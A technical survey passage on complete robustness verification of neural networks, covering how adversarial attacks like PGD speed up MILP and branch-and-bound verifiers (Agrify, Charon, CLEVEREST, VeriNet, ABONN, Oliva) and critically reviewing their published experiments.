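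This happens only if the attack comes close enough. The earlier attack with step size 0.2 ended at (0.4, 0.4), and that distance leaves both binary variables in place. A remedy that takes little compute is to test points between the counterexample and the last safe point, (0.2, 0.2). The midpoint is (0.3, 0.3), so a single run of the network would be enough here.

Larger regions generally contain more unstable neurons. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same effect from merging the regions around several inputs to check them together.

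*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* shows that computing neuron ranges over a smaller region can make verification much faster. On a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and a query distance of 0.1, MIPVerify took an average of 3.5 s per image when it computed the ranges only over images within that distance. It took 58 s when it computed them over all valid images and imposed the distance limit only afterwards, and the average number of subproblems rose from 1.9 to 650. On the same network, the number of unstable neurons rises sharply once the distance passes 0.102, so an attack that overshoots slightly can lose much of the benefit.

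MIPVerify can also search for the smallest perturbation, and its users can set an upper limit on the distance. Zhu and colleagues point out that users have no good way to choose this limit, which Agrify takes from the attack. The tutorial for MIPVerify shows what a good limit is worth on one image of a 7, when the target label is 9:

| Upper limit on the distance | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
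| None | Smallest perturbation 0.046 | 41.4 s |
| 0.05 | Smallest perturbation 0.046 | 14.1 s |
| 0.03 | Infeasible | 0.6 s |

A limit of 0.15 gave no speedup. Gurobi needed 44.8 s with it, and 42.7 s and 44.1 s in two runs without a limit. These are single runs on one image, but they suggest that an attack distance three times the true one may not help.

### Why the smaller ball loses nothing

Let ε* be the distance to the nearest counterexample, and suppose PGD has found a real counterexample at distance ε̂. The following argument shows that searching only the ε̂-ball still gives ε*.

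1. Since PGD's point is a counterexample, ε* ≤ ε̂. The nearest counterexample therefore lies in the ε̂-ball.
2. The neuron ranges hold for every input in that ball, so the MILP reproduces the network exactly there.
3. The feasible points of the MILP are therefore exactly the counterexamples in the ball. The nearest of these is the nearest of all.

The argument holds regardless of how good the attack is. A poor attack gives a larger ball and a slower search, but the same minimum.

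The limit also helps Gurobi discard subproblems. When minimising, Gurobi can drop any subproblem whose lower bound exceeds the best distance found so far. In one of the tutorial's runs without a limit, the first solution had distance 0.497, and Gurobi took about 38 of its 52 seconds to reach 0.046. With an attack distance as the limit, it could have dropped any subproblem whose lower bound exceeded that distance from the start.

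### Conditions the published algorithm leaves open

Zhu and colleagues claim that Agrify is complete. They argue that symbolic propagation may give a wider range than the exact one, but that this only adds an unnecessary binary variable and doesn't change the result. This is correct for ranges that are too wide, but the guarantee can still fail if a range is too narrow for the region searched, or if the attack and the MILP concern different labels.

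The published algorithm does not specify a value for ε̂ when the attack finds no counterexample, which is common. On a digit classifier trained for ε = 0.4, the figures in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* imply that PGD found a counterexample for only 57 percent of the correctly classified images that had one. It missed more often when the nearest counterexample was close to the edge of the allowed region.

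If the attack fails, the safe choice is to use ε itself as the distance, because guessing a smaller one can produce a false proof. This happens with h2 from the running example if the margin is changed to 0.3 − ReLU(h2). The network is not robust at ε = 0.5, because at (0.5, −0.5) h2 is 0.4 and the margin is −0.1. But PGD started at the centre never moves, because h2 is negative there and the gradient is zero. If the program then used 0.2 as its distance, it would compute the range [−1, −0.2] for h2 and replace the neuron's output with 0. The margin would become a constant 0.3, the MILP would be infeasible, and the program would return "robust".

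The attack can also succeed at a distance ε̂ greater than ε, since the algorithm gives PGD the input x but not ε. Ranges computed over this larger ball remain valid within ε but are wider than necessary. In the running example with ε = 0.2, ranges computed for an attack distance of 0.4 leave two neurons unstable, while ranges computed for 0.2 leave none. A program should therefore compute the ranges using the smaller of ε and ε̂.

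The attack distance ε̂ cannot shrink the MILP for a yes-or-no query about robustness within radius ε. If ε̂ ≤ ε, the attack has already found a counterexample, so no MILP is needed. If ε̂ > ε, the ball of radius ε is smaller, and a verifier can use it without running an attack. The distance helps only when the task is to find the smallest adversarial perturbation.

The published algorithm also uses mismatched regions, because it computes the ranges over the ε̂-ball but passes ε to the function that builds the MILP. If ε̂ is smaller than ε, the MILP may admit inputs for which the ranges are wrong. For example, with ranges from the 0.3-ball, the MILP treats h1 as always active. At (−0.5, −0.5), the real neuron outputs 0, but the MILP uses −0.4 and computes a margin of 1.5 instead of 1.1.

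Such errors are harmless as long as the MILP minimises the same distance that the attack measured, because they occur only at distances greater than ε̂, and a real counterexample at ε̂ or closer is always available to the solver. Adding the constraint that the distance be at most ε̂ removes the errors.

The objective that Zhu and colleagues print minimises ε1 + ε2 + ε3, the sum of the changes to three inputs, whereas ε̂ is the largest single change. In the running example, every point with x1 + x2 = 0.5 gives the same objective value, so the solver could return (0.3, 0.2), at distance 0.3, instead of the nearest counterexample, at distance 0.25. If the changes keep their signs, lowering an input also reduces the objective.

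Taking absolute values would not be enough, because a counterexample that changes one pixel by 0.6 has a smaller sum than one that changes two pixels by 0.4 each, but lies outside the ball of radius 0.4. The standard remedy, given in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, is to minimise one variable t that is at least as large as every pixel's increase or decrease. This adds no binary variables.

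Agrify's code may already do this, since Zhu and colleagues report distances close to MIPVerify's. But MIPVerify minimises the sum of absolute changes by default, according to the *Single Image* page of its documentation, and Zhu and colleagues do not say which measure they used.

They also print a strict inequality, requiring the rival class's score to exceed the correct class's score. Read literally, this leaves the problem without a minimum. In the running example, there are violations at every distance above 0.25 but none at 0.25. MIPVerify avoids this by counting a tie as a violation, and it also lets users require the rival's score to be higher by a fixed amount.

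The choice of rival label causes a more serious problem. By default, Agrify's MILP checks only the runner-up, the label with the second-highest score on the original input. If PGD has found a counterexample with a different label, the MILP can be infeasible, and Agrify would then return "robust" despite the counterexample.

For the image of a 7 in MIPVerify's tutorial, the nearest input that the network labels 8 is more than twice as far away (0.104) as the nearest it labels 9 (0.046). If PGD found a 9 at distance 0.05 and the MILP searched only for an 8 within that distance, the MILP would have no solution. The runner-up is not always the nearest rival either. In the earlier example of a 7, the most dangerous rival changed with ε.

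Checking all nine rival labels can take less than nine times as long as checking one. On the tutorial's image, with a distance limit of 0.15, Gurobi took 532 s for label 8 alone and 45 s for label 9 alone. It solved a single program that allowed either label in 24 s, because it didn't have to find the exact distance to the nearest 8. A program that allowed all nine rivals took 102 s.

A version of Agrify that meets all these conditions would proceed as follows:

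1. Run the attack and check the counterexample on the real network.
2. For a yes-or-no query, return "not robust" if ε̂ ≤ ε. Otherwise verify the ε-ball in the usual way.
3. For the smallest perturbation up to ε, let R be the smaller of ε and ε̂, or ε if the attack failed.
4. Compute the neuron ranges over the R-ball and restrict the MILP to that ball.
5. Allow every rival label and minimise the largest change to any coordinate.

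If the MILP is infeasible, there is no counterexample within ε. When each rival class has its own program, the minimum distance found for one can serve as the distance limit for the next.

### What Agrify's measurements show

Zhu and colleagues compared Agrify with MIPVerify, Neurify and Venus. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) describes Venus, which also solves MILPs but speeds them up by finding dependencies between neurons. A dependency exists when fixing the state of one unstable neuron also determines the state of another. Each dependency rules out a quarter of the on-off patterns.

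The running example has such a dependency at ε = 0.5. If h1 is inactive, h2 must be inactive too, which Venus could express as a2 ≤ a1, where a1 and a2 are the binary variables for h1 and h2. Venus looks for dependencies during the search, where more of them appear as the solver fixes neurons. It also splits the input region into smaller parts and uses symbolic propagation. It stops at the first violation it finds within ε, which may not be the nearest.

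The experiment used the first 100 images of the MNIST test set, a collection of handwritten digits, at ε = 15/255. Each tool had one hour per image and 24 hours per network. The table gives total times.

| Hidden neurons | Agrify | MIPVerify | Venus | Neurify | MIPVerify's time divided by Agrify's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 203 s | 1,452 s | 50 s | 799 s | 7.2 |
| 60 | 566 s | 2,262 s | 67 s | Out of time | 4.0 |
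| 1,024 | 24,731 s | 69,054 s | 5,032 s | Out of memory | 2.8 |
| 500, trained for robustness | 1,028 s | 36,495 s | 36,377 s | Out of time | 35.5 |

In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues claim a speedup of up to 69 times, but the largest ratio between completed runs is about 36. They also write that Agrify was superior on all four networks, but then name Venus as the fastest on the first three, where Venus was four to eight times as fast as Agrify. Neurify ran on only one thread of a 32-core machine, so its times are weak evidence of how fast it could have run.

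Venus and Agrify solved different problems. On the smallest network, 96 of the 99 correctly classified images had a counterexample within ε. For each of these images, Agrify had to find the nearest counterexample and prove that none was closer, while Venus could return any within ε. The counterexamples from Venus and Neurify on this network changed pixels by the full 15 steps, whereas some of Agrify's lay close to the original image. Venus's times therefore exclude most of the computation needed to find the smallest perturbation. A user who only needs to know whether a counterexample exists within ε could have stopped Agrify as soon as PGD found one.

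Venus covers all rival classes, so comparing its counts of robust images with Agrify's tests the runner-up shortcut. Both tools reported 3, 12 and 15 robust images on the first three networks. On the fourth, Agrify reported 94, while Venus proved 90 and left four undecided. The comparison therefore reveals no false proofs from the shortcut, although matching totals do not guarantee that the tools agreed on every image. Venus is also an imperfect reference, since rounding errors led it to return some false counterexamples.

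Using the attack distance cannot account for most of the 36-fold speedup on the fourth network. Of the 98 images that this network classified correctly, 94 were robust at ε. For these images, any adversarial example is farther away than ε, so the ε̂-ball would have been larger than the region MIPVerify already used.

Tighter neuron ranges are also an unlikely explanation, because the network has only one hidden layer, and interval arithmetic already gives exact ranges for it. The number of rival classes may have contributed, since Agrify's MILP includes only one and MIPVerify's may have had to include all nine. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* reports results for the same network at ε = 0.1, where MIPVerify's bounds ruled out almost none of the rivals. By default, MIPVerify also spends up to 20 s on each range it tries to tighten with a MILP, which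 on this network would affect only the output scores.

Zhu and colleagues report no run of Agrify without the attack, so their experiment can't separate these causes. The other three networks are a better test of the idea, because 84 to 97 percent of their images had counterexamples within ε, so an attack could shrink the region for those images. Agrify was 2.8 to 7.2 times as fast as MIPVerify on these networks, though part of that speedup may also come from the symbolic ranges or the single rival.

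The results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, are similar. Both networks were non-robust on nearly all of the 87 images tested.

| Hidden neurons | Agrify | MIPVerify | Ratio | Images with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 351 s | 1,548 s | 4.4 | 85 |
| 60 | 1,042 s | 3,303 s | 3.2 | 86 |

For ten sample images, one from each class, the two tools found counterexamples with the same labels. Zhu and colleagues write that they left out Venus and Neurify because these tools do not support the network architecture. But the layer sizes match those of the two smallest digit networks, on which they had run Venus and Neurify. The clothing results therefore confirm the advantage over MIPVerify but do not add to the comparison with faster verifiers.

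### Skipping queries beyond a known attack distance

An attack distance also helps when a verifier checks the same image at several values of ε. A counterexample at distance 4 shows that the network is not robust at ε = 4 or any larger value, so one attack answers all of those queries. Deng, He and colleagues (2026) apply this rule in *FOCUSBRANCH* before running their verifier.

FocusBranch measures distance by the number of changed pixels, each of which may take any valid value. Before verification, Deng and colleagues run σ-zero, an attack that searches for counterexamples with few changed pixels. For each image, they record the smallest number of pixels known to change the label, and they skip every query that allows that many changes or more.

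One fully connected network classified all 100 test images correctly. The attack removed 10 of them from the queries that allowed three changed pixels, 28 at four, 43 at five and 54 at six. Across all 13 networks, the rule removed about a quarter of the queries on correctly classified images and left 3,189. FocusBranch proved 2,799 of these (87.8 percent) robust. This rate excludes the removed queries, which were already known to be not robust.

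The attack and the verifier have to measure distance in the same way here too. For a network that classifies colour images, Deng and colleagues used attack results from earlier work instead of σ-zero, because σ-zero counts changed colour values while FocusBranch counts changed pixels. One changed pixel can count as three changes under σ-zero's measure.

FocusBranch uses the attack distance to avoid whole queries, but not to narrow neuron ranges or remove binary variables, so the remaining queries are no easier to solve. It first tries to prove robustness with linear bounds and splits the set of allowed pixel changes when these bounds are too loose. It uses a MILP only for subproblems it cannot split any further.

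## Alternating attacks with abstraction and refinement

A verifier can run an attack each time a proof attempt fails, instead of only once at the start. Hard queries involve many failed attempts, and each new attack can search a smaller region or start from a better point. Charon (2019) attacks ever smaller parts of the input region, and VeriNet (2020) starts its attacks at points that a relaxation could not rule out. CLEVEREST (2022) attacks simplified versions of the network.

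### Charon: attack, prove, split

Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization + Abstraction*, give the following procedure for a region of inputs and a correct label:

1. Run PGD in the region and keep x*, the input with the lowest margin it finds.
2. If the margin at x* is zero or below, return x* as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise choose an abstract domain and try to prove the region safe with it.
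4. If the proof fails, cut the region in two at some value of one input, and start again from step 1 on each part.
5. Return "robust" once there is a proof for every part.

An abstract domain is a family of shapes used to enclose all the values a layer can produce. Charon has two domains, intervals and zonotopes. Intervals give boxes, as in interval arithmetic. Zonotopes are polytopes symmetric about a centre, and they can represent two neurons rising and falling together. Charon can also keep several shapes per layer instead of one, which gives tighter bounds but takes longer.

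Anderson and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a small network that computes "exclusive or", assigning label 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and label 0 otherwise. The claim is that the network assigns label 1 whenever both inputs are between 0.3 and 0.7. With s = x1 + x2, the margin is 2·ReLU(s) − 4·ReLU(s − 1) − 1, which never falls below 0.2 in this square, so the claim is true. The table adds the interval arithmetic bound for each region.

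| Range of x1 | Range of x2 | Interval bound on the margin | Domain chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 | −1.4 | Zonotopes | Split |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.6 | Zonotopes | Proved |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 | −1.0 | Zonotopes | Split |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.42 | 0.12 | Intervals | Proved |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.42 to 0.7 | −0.76 | Zonotopes | Proved |

The number of splits depends on the relaxation as well as the cuts. The triangle relaxation would verify the whole square without splitting it, with a bound of exactly 0.2.

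Splitting also helps the attack find counterexamples. In the earlier example with margin 0.3 − ReLU(h2) and h2 = x1 − x2 − 0.6, PGD never moved from the centre of the square, although (0.5, −0.5) is a counterexample. Suppose Charon halves x1, then x2, then x1 again, and PGD always starts at the centre of a part. Interval bounds verify the three parts that contain no counterexample. In the remaining part, h2 is 0.025 at the centre, so the gradient is no longer zero and PGD reaches the counterexample.

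### δ-completeness

This procedure may run forever. If the lowest margin in a region is zero and occurs at a single point, no sound method can prove robustness on any part that contains this point, and PGD may keep landing near it without hitting it. Anderson and colleagues therefore change step 2 to accept any x* whose margin is at most δ, a small positive number that the user sets. They call such a point a δ-counterexample. An algorithm is δ-complete if it returns a δ-counterexample whenever it fails to prove robustness.

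A "robust" answer is still a proof, but a "not robust" answer may now be wrong. In the variant of the running example with margin 1.7 − ReLU(h1) − ReLU(h2), the true minimum is 0.1. With δ = 0.2, Charon would return (0.5, 0.5) even though the network labels that point correctly and is robust. The tolerance applies to the scores, so a δ-counterexample need not lie near a real one even when one exists. Running the network once on the returned point shows whether the margin there is zero or below. If it is positive, the query is undecided, so Charon is not complete in the usual sense.

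*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the same paper, proves in its appendix that the modified procedure ends. Let D be the diameter of the original region. The proof assumes that every cut multiplies the diameter by at most a fixed factor λ < 1, and that the shape enclosing the outputs is less than K times as wide as the input region. After k cuts, the outputs of a part therefore lie within K · λᵏ · D of each other. Once this bound is below δ/2, no score in the part differs from its value at x* by more than δ/2. If the margin at x* is above δ, every margin in the part is then above zero, and the abstract domain proves it.

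This gives little indication of running time on images. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, the region is a cube with 784 dimensions, and halving one side shortens its diameter by about 0.05 percent. Halving the diameter takes 784 successive cuts, each of which can double the number of parts. Anderson and colleagues say that keeping cuts away from the region's edge is enough to satisfy the first assumption, but the cuts must also divide different sides, because a rule that always cut the same side would leave the others at full length.

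### Learning which domain to use and where to cut

Charon makes the choices in steps 3 and 4 with a learned policy. The policy receives four numbers:

- the distance from the centre of the region to x*
- the margin at x*
- the size of the network's gradient at x*
- the average side length of the region.

It multiplies them by a matrix of weights to get five outputs. Two outputs determine whether to use intervals or zonotopes and how many shapes to use. Two more determine whether to cut the longest side or the input with the most influence on the correct label's score. The last determines where to place the cut between the centre of the region and x*.

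By these counts, there are about twenty weights to learn. Anderson and colleagues kept the number small because they trained with Bayesian optimisation, which handles only a few tens of dimensions. Bayesian optimisation suits functions that are slow to evaluate and have no useful gradient. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses the model to pick the weights with the greatest expected improvement, runs Charon with them and updates the model.

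Training counts each query as its running time if Charon solves it within 700 s and as 1,400 s otherwise, and searches for the weights that minimise the total. A larger penalty for unsolved queries would favour slower but more precise domains. The training set had only 12 queries, all about a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, yet Anderson and colleagues then applied the policy to image classifiers. A poor policy can slow Charon down but cannot produce a false proof, because both domains are sound and the parts always cover the whole region.

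### What Charon's experiments measured

The main experiment had 602 queries on seven classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Each query allowed all pixels above a brightness threshold to become brighter, up to white. Each tool had 1,000 seconds of processor time per query.

Charon solved 59.7 percent more queries than AI2, an earlier verifier, when AI2 used up to 64 zonotopes, and 84.7 percent more when AI2 used one. Part of this lead comes from Charon's attack, since AI2 never returns counterexamples. On queries that both tools solved, Charon was 6.15 times as fast as AI2 with 64 zonotopes but only 1.12 times as fast as AI2 with one.

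On the 585 queries on networks without convolutional layers, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. ReluVal also splits the input region, but it uses a fixed rule and runs no attack. Charon found counterexamples for 123 queries, Reluplex for one and ReluVal for none.

These results show that an attack helps, but they don't show that running it repeatedly is better than running it once. Anderson and colleagues do not report how many of the 123 counterexamples PGD found before the first split. If PGD had found nearly all of them by that point, a single attack before the proof would have worked as well.

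The evidence for the learned policy is also indirect. ReluVal solved only 35 to 70 percent of the robust queries that Charon solved, which Anderson and colleagues attribute to learning. But ReluVal also uses a different abstract domain, which their software did not support. Running Charon with a fixed policy would have separated the two effects.

### CLEVEREST: attacking a simplified network

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, simplifies the network instead of dividing the inputs. A verifier first checks a smaller network whose margin is never larger than the real network's, so if the small network is robust, the real one is too. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the tool tries it on the real network. A counterexample that fails there is spurious and shows that the small network is too coarse, so the tool restores some detail and checks again.

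CEGAR-NN, an earlier tool, simplifies a network by merging neurons in the same layer that affect the output in the same direction. It then refines the network by undoing merges until the spurious counterexample disappears. For example, in the variant with margin 1.7 − ReLU(h1) − ReLU(h2), h1 is always larger than h2 in the square, so replacing h2 with a second copy of h1 can only lower the margin. The simplified margin is 1.7 − 2·ReLU(h1). At (0.2, 0.2) it is −0.3, while the real margin is 0.7, so this point is a spurious counterexample. Undoing the merge restores the original network, which a verifier can prove robust.

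PGD finds that spurious counterexample in one step from the centre, so there is no need to run a verifier on the simplified network. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CLEVEREST*, build their method on this observation:

1. Simplify the network.
2. Attack the simplified network with PGD.
3. If PGD finds a counterexample, try it on the real network. If it holds there, return "not robust". Otherwise refine the simplified network and go back to step 2.
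4. If PGD finds nothing, run the verifier on the simplified network. Return "robust" if it finds a proof. If it finds a counterexample, treat it as in step 3.

Only the verifier can return "robust", so the attack does not weaken the guarantee. On a robust query, no attack on the real network can succeed, but attacks on its simplified versions can still save verifier calls.

Zhao and colleagues also use PGD in step 1. They attack the network after each merge and stop as soon as an attack succeeds, keeping the version from just before that merge. The search therefore starts from a network that PGD did not successfully attack, which avoids several rounds of refinement.

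They tested both uses on 90 queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. All 90 are robust, so each needs at least one verifier call. Each query had a three-hour time limit, and each attack had ten restarts of ten steps.

| Where PGD runs | Queries solved | Verifier calls per query |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (CEGAR-NN) | 41 | 2.24 |
| During merging | 55 | 2.49 |
| During refinement | 61 | 1.09 |
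| Both (CLEVEREST) | 62 | 1.00 |

The attacks took 0.26 s per query on average, compared with 1,006.94 s for CEGAR-NN's verifier calls. The total time fell much less, because the final proof still has to run. On queries that both tools solved, total time averaged 3,584 s with CEGAR-NN and 2,076 s with CLEVEREST.

Speed explains only part of the rise from 41 to 62 solved queries. On 28 of the queries that CEGAR-NN failed to solve, its verifier, Marabou, had wrongly declared a simplified network robust. Zhao and colleagues noticed these errors because PGD found counterexamples on those networks. The developers confirmed the fault and traced it to networks that contain both very large and very small weights. The rise from 55 to 62 is a fairer measure of the refinement loop, since neither of those versions had such errors. On the queries that both versions solved, attacking during refinement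 gave an average speedup of 1.64 times.

Zhao and colleagues report a much larger speedup, 29.52 times, on 900 robustness queries, nearly all of them non-robust. But the comparison favours CLEVEREST. As printed, the merging procedure first attacks the original network with PGD and returns the network unchanged if the attack succeeds. The comparison tool then ran Marabou on this network even though PGD had already found a counterexample, whereas CLEVEREST attacked it again and stopped. A single attack before verification would probably have saved most of the same time.

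Faster refutation also speeds up the bisection search for the largest safe distance. In six hours per query, CLEVEREST completed an average of 3.35 bisection steps over 20 queries, while the version without attacks during refinement completed 1.2.

### VeriNet: starting the attack where the proof failed

Charon and CLEVEREST provide little guidance on where to start an attack. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) takes the starting point from the failed proof. Its tool, VeriNet, computes linear bounds by symbolic propagation. For each rival label, it then uses a linear-programming solver to look for an input at which these bounds do not exclude a violation. If there is no such input, VeriNet stops considering that label in the current branch and all branches below it.

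Otherwise it runs the real network on the solver's point. If the point is not a counterexample, VeriNet moves it by gradient descent to lower the margin to that rival, keeping it inside the allowed region. The descent stops at a counterexample, after a fixed number of steps, or when the margin hardly changes. If the descent finds no counterexample for any remaining rival, VeriNet splits a neuron and repeats the procedure on both sides of the split.

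The example with margin 0.3 − ReLU(h2) shows why repeating it can help. The bounds do not rule out any point where x1 − x2 is at least 0.5, so the solver may return (0.5, 0). There h2 is −0.1, so the gradient is zero and the descent cannot move. VeriNet then splits h2. On the inactive side the margin is always 0.3, so that side has no counterexample. On the active side the neuron is linear and the bounds are exact, so any point the solver returns is a real counterexample. This example needs only one split, while the Charon example needed three cuts.

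On three digit classifiers, VeriNet found a counterexample for all 453 queries known to be non-robust, taking less than a second on each. Neurify, the verifier it was compared with, exceeded the one-hour limit on several of them. If each timeout is counted as an hour, VeriNet was 4,068 times as fast in total. It had to split on only one of the 453 queries, so Henriksen and Lomuscio credit nearly all of the speedup to the gradient search. Because the first search almost always sufficed, the experiment provides little evidence about the value of later ones. It also didn't compare the gradient search with PGD from random starts.

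VeriNet left more queries unresolved on larger networks. On a convolutional classifier with 56,384 ReLUs, it found counterexamples for 23 of 50 images at the largest distance tested. It neither proved nor refuted robustness for the other 27, and without a later proof we can't tell how many of those searches were for counterexamples that don't exist.

### The cost on robust queries

On a robust query, a single attack before the proof wastes a fixed amount of time, but the time wasted by repeated attacks grows with the search. A search that ends with r proved parts has made r − 1 splits and examined 2r − 1 regions. Charon attacks all of them, because it runs PGD before each proof attempt. VeriNet attacks only where a proof has failed, which happens r − 1 times. In the "exclusive or" example, Charon attacks five regions and VeriNet attacks two. With 1,000 proved parts and 0.05 s of attack per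 region, attacking in Charon's order would waste about 100 s, compared with about 50 s in VeriNet's.

Charon makes up for some of the time spent on attacks by reusing x*, which supplies three of the policy's four inputs and helps to place the cut. VeriNet saves time by ending searches that stop making progress. CLEVEREST limits each attack to 100 points and stands to lose the smallest share of its time, because a verifier call takes thousands of times as long as an attack.

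Li, Song and Li (2026) drop the attack inside the search in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*. To choose which neuron to split, they need a point that shows where the relaxation is too loose. They reject PGD because a failed attack returns a point that doesn't violate the property, even in the relaxed network. Linear-programming solvers do return suitable points, but they usually run on the CPU and would slow down a verifier that runs on a GPU.

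The DRG-BaB tool reuses the linear lower bound on the margin, w · x + b, from bound propagation. This bound is lowest at the corner of the input box where inputs with positive weights take their minimum values and inputs with negative weights take their maximum values. In the example with margin 0.3 − ReLU(h2), the bound is 0.1 − 0.2·x1 + 0.2·x2. Its lowest corner is (0.5, −0.5), which is the counterexample that PGD missed when it started from the centre.

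If the corner is not a counterexample, DRG-BaB favours neurons whose relaxed output is far above their real output at that corner and strongly influences the bound. Its results against BaBSR, an established splitting rule, are mixed. On a deep image classifier, DRG-BaB reduced the average number of branches from 1,699 to 8. On a wide one, the average rose from 33,533 to 52,884 because a few hard queries needed very large searches, although DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93 percent of the queries.

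## Searching first where a violation is likely

A verifier that has split a query into many subproblems must choose which one to examine next. One counterexample ends the search, so a good choice can avoid most of the work on a non-robust query. Proving robustness requires closing every subproblem, whatever the order. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) treat this choice as a separate part of the algorithm, alongside the splitting rule and the bounds. They note that Reluplex, Planet and Neurify had no strategy for it.

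### What the order can save

Suppose a query needs three levels of splits, so its search tree has eight leaves, and exactly one leaf contains a counterexample. A verifier examines one leaf in the best case, eight in the worst case, and 4.5 on average if it visits them in random order.

The verifier also spends time on the subproblems above the leaves, which bring the tree's total to 15. The table counts bound computations. It assumes that the verifier bounds both halves after each split, that only leaves can be settled, and that the counterexample is equally likely to be in any leaf.

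| Order | Best | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always towards the counterexample | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Depth first, left half first | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| Level by level (breadth first) | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Any order, if the network is robust | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Perfect guidance saves at most about half of the work here, but the saving grows quickly as the tree gets deeper. With ten levels of splits, the direct route takes 21 bound computations, while the full tree takes 2,047.

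A good search order helps most when counterexamples are rare, which is also when PGD is more likely to have missed them. If k of n leaves contain a counterexample, a random order reaches the first such leaf after (n + 1)/(k + 1) leaves on average. With eight leaves, that average is 4.5 if one contains a counterexample and 2.25 if three do.

### ABONN: scoring subproblems by depth and bound

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, built ABONN, which estimates how likely each subproblem is to contain a counterexample. A subproblem that the bound has proved safe scores −∞, and one with a confirmed counterexample scores +∞. For all others,

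score = λ · depth / K + (1 − λ) · p / p_min.

Here p is the lower bound on the margin, which is negative for every undecided subproblem, and K is the number of ReLUs in the network. For the second ratio to stay between 0 and 1, p_min must be the lowest bound found. The weight λ is 0.5 by default.

ABONN considers depth because every split tightens the relaxation, so a bound that is still negative deep in the tree is less likely to be a false alarm. It also considers the bound itself, since a value far below zero suggests a real violation. In an example by Fukuda and colleagues, the whole query has a bound of −2.7 and its two halves have bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. ABONN splits the half with −2.65 first and finds a counterexample after five bound computations, while breadth-first search takes seven.

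In practice, the depth term has little influence. The largest network in the experiments has 6,756 ReLUs, so ten extra levels of depth add only 0.0007 to the score. A difference of 0.15 percent of p_min between two bounds outweighs that.

ABONN uses the scores in a search modelled on Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores promising branches most often but still returns to neglected ones. Each step works as follows:

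1. Start at the root. As long as the current subproblem has already been split, move to the half with the larger value of R + c · √(2 ln N / n). R is the half's score, n is the number of subproblems examined in that half, and N is the number examined under the current subproblem, including itself.
2. On reaching an unsplit subproblem, choose a neuron with an existing rule, DeepSplit, and split on it.
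3. Bound both halves, run the real network on any counterexample the relaxation proposes, and score the halves.
4. Give each ancestor the higher score of its two halves, and update the counts.

The search ends when the root's score reaches +∞, which means "not robust", or −∞, which means "robust". ABONN makes no random choices.

The square-root term raises the value of branches where fewer subproblems have been examined, and c sets the size of the increase. Suppose one half has a score of 0.45 with 17 subproblems examined, and the other has a score of 0.30 with 3 examined. With the default c = 0.2 and N = 21, their values are 0.57 and 0.58, so ABONN returns to the second half. With c = 0, it would stay with the first. Fukuda and colleagues found that c = 0.2 was the best setting in two of their three parameter studies and slightly worse than c = 0 in the third.

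Each step calls the bounding procedure twice, as any split does. Walking down from the root adds a few comparisons per level, which take far less time than solving a linear program.

### Oliva: greedy search and simulated annealing

Much the same group followed ABONN with Oliva, which uses the same score but replaces the tree search with two simpler strategies (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*).

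The greedy variant drops the bonus and always moves to the half with the higher score. Each ancestor has the highest score found below it, so this leads to the highest-scoring open subproblem in the tree. The score gives depth so little weight that this is nearly always the subproblem with the lowest bound.

The second variant borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts many poor moves at first and fewer as a "temperature" T falls. At each level of the walk down, Oliva computes

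q = exp(−(higher score − lower score) / T).

With probability q, Oliva picks one of the two halves at random, with equal chances. Otherwise it takes the half with the higher score. T starts at 1 and shrinks by 1 percent per step. If the scores differ by 0.1, the lower-scoring half has a 45 percent chance of being picked at the start, 38 percent after 100 steps and about 6.5 percent after 300. The search is therefore close to random for its first hundred steps. Proved branches have a score of −∞, so Oliva never enters them again.

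Randomness lets a user repeat a failed search with a different seed. On 34 non-robust queries, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues found that repeated runs of this variant solved several that ABONN had missed. ABONN failed to solve one of these even when run past the time limit. But the comparison favours Oliva because each repeated run had a fresh time budget.

### What the two experiments measured

Both teams compared their tools with a breadth-first verifier that uses the same bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons, so any difference in performance should come from the search order alone. They also ran α,β-CROWN, and the comparison for Oliva also included NeuralSAT. The queries concerned robustness on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each tool had 1,000 s per query on a machine with eight processor cores.

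ABONN solved 397 of 552 queries, compared with 249 for α,β-CROWN and 230 for the breadth-first verifier. All of ABONN's gain over the breadth-first verifier came from the photograph networks.

| Network | ReLUs | Queries | Breadth first | α,β-CROWN | ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two layers | 512 | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| Digits, four layers | 1,024 | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 4,852 | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
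| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |

Fukuda and colleagues claim speed-ups for single queries of up to 15.2 times on digits and 24.7 times on photographs.

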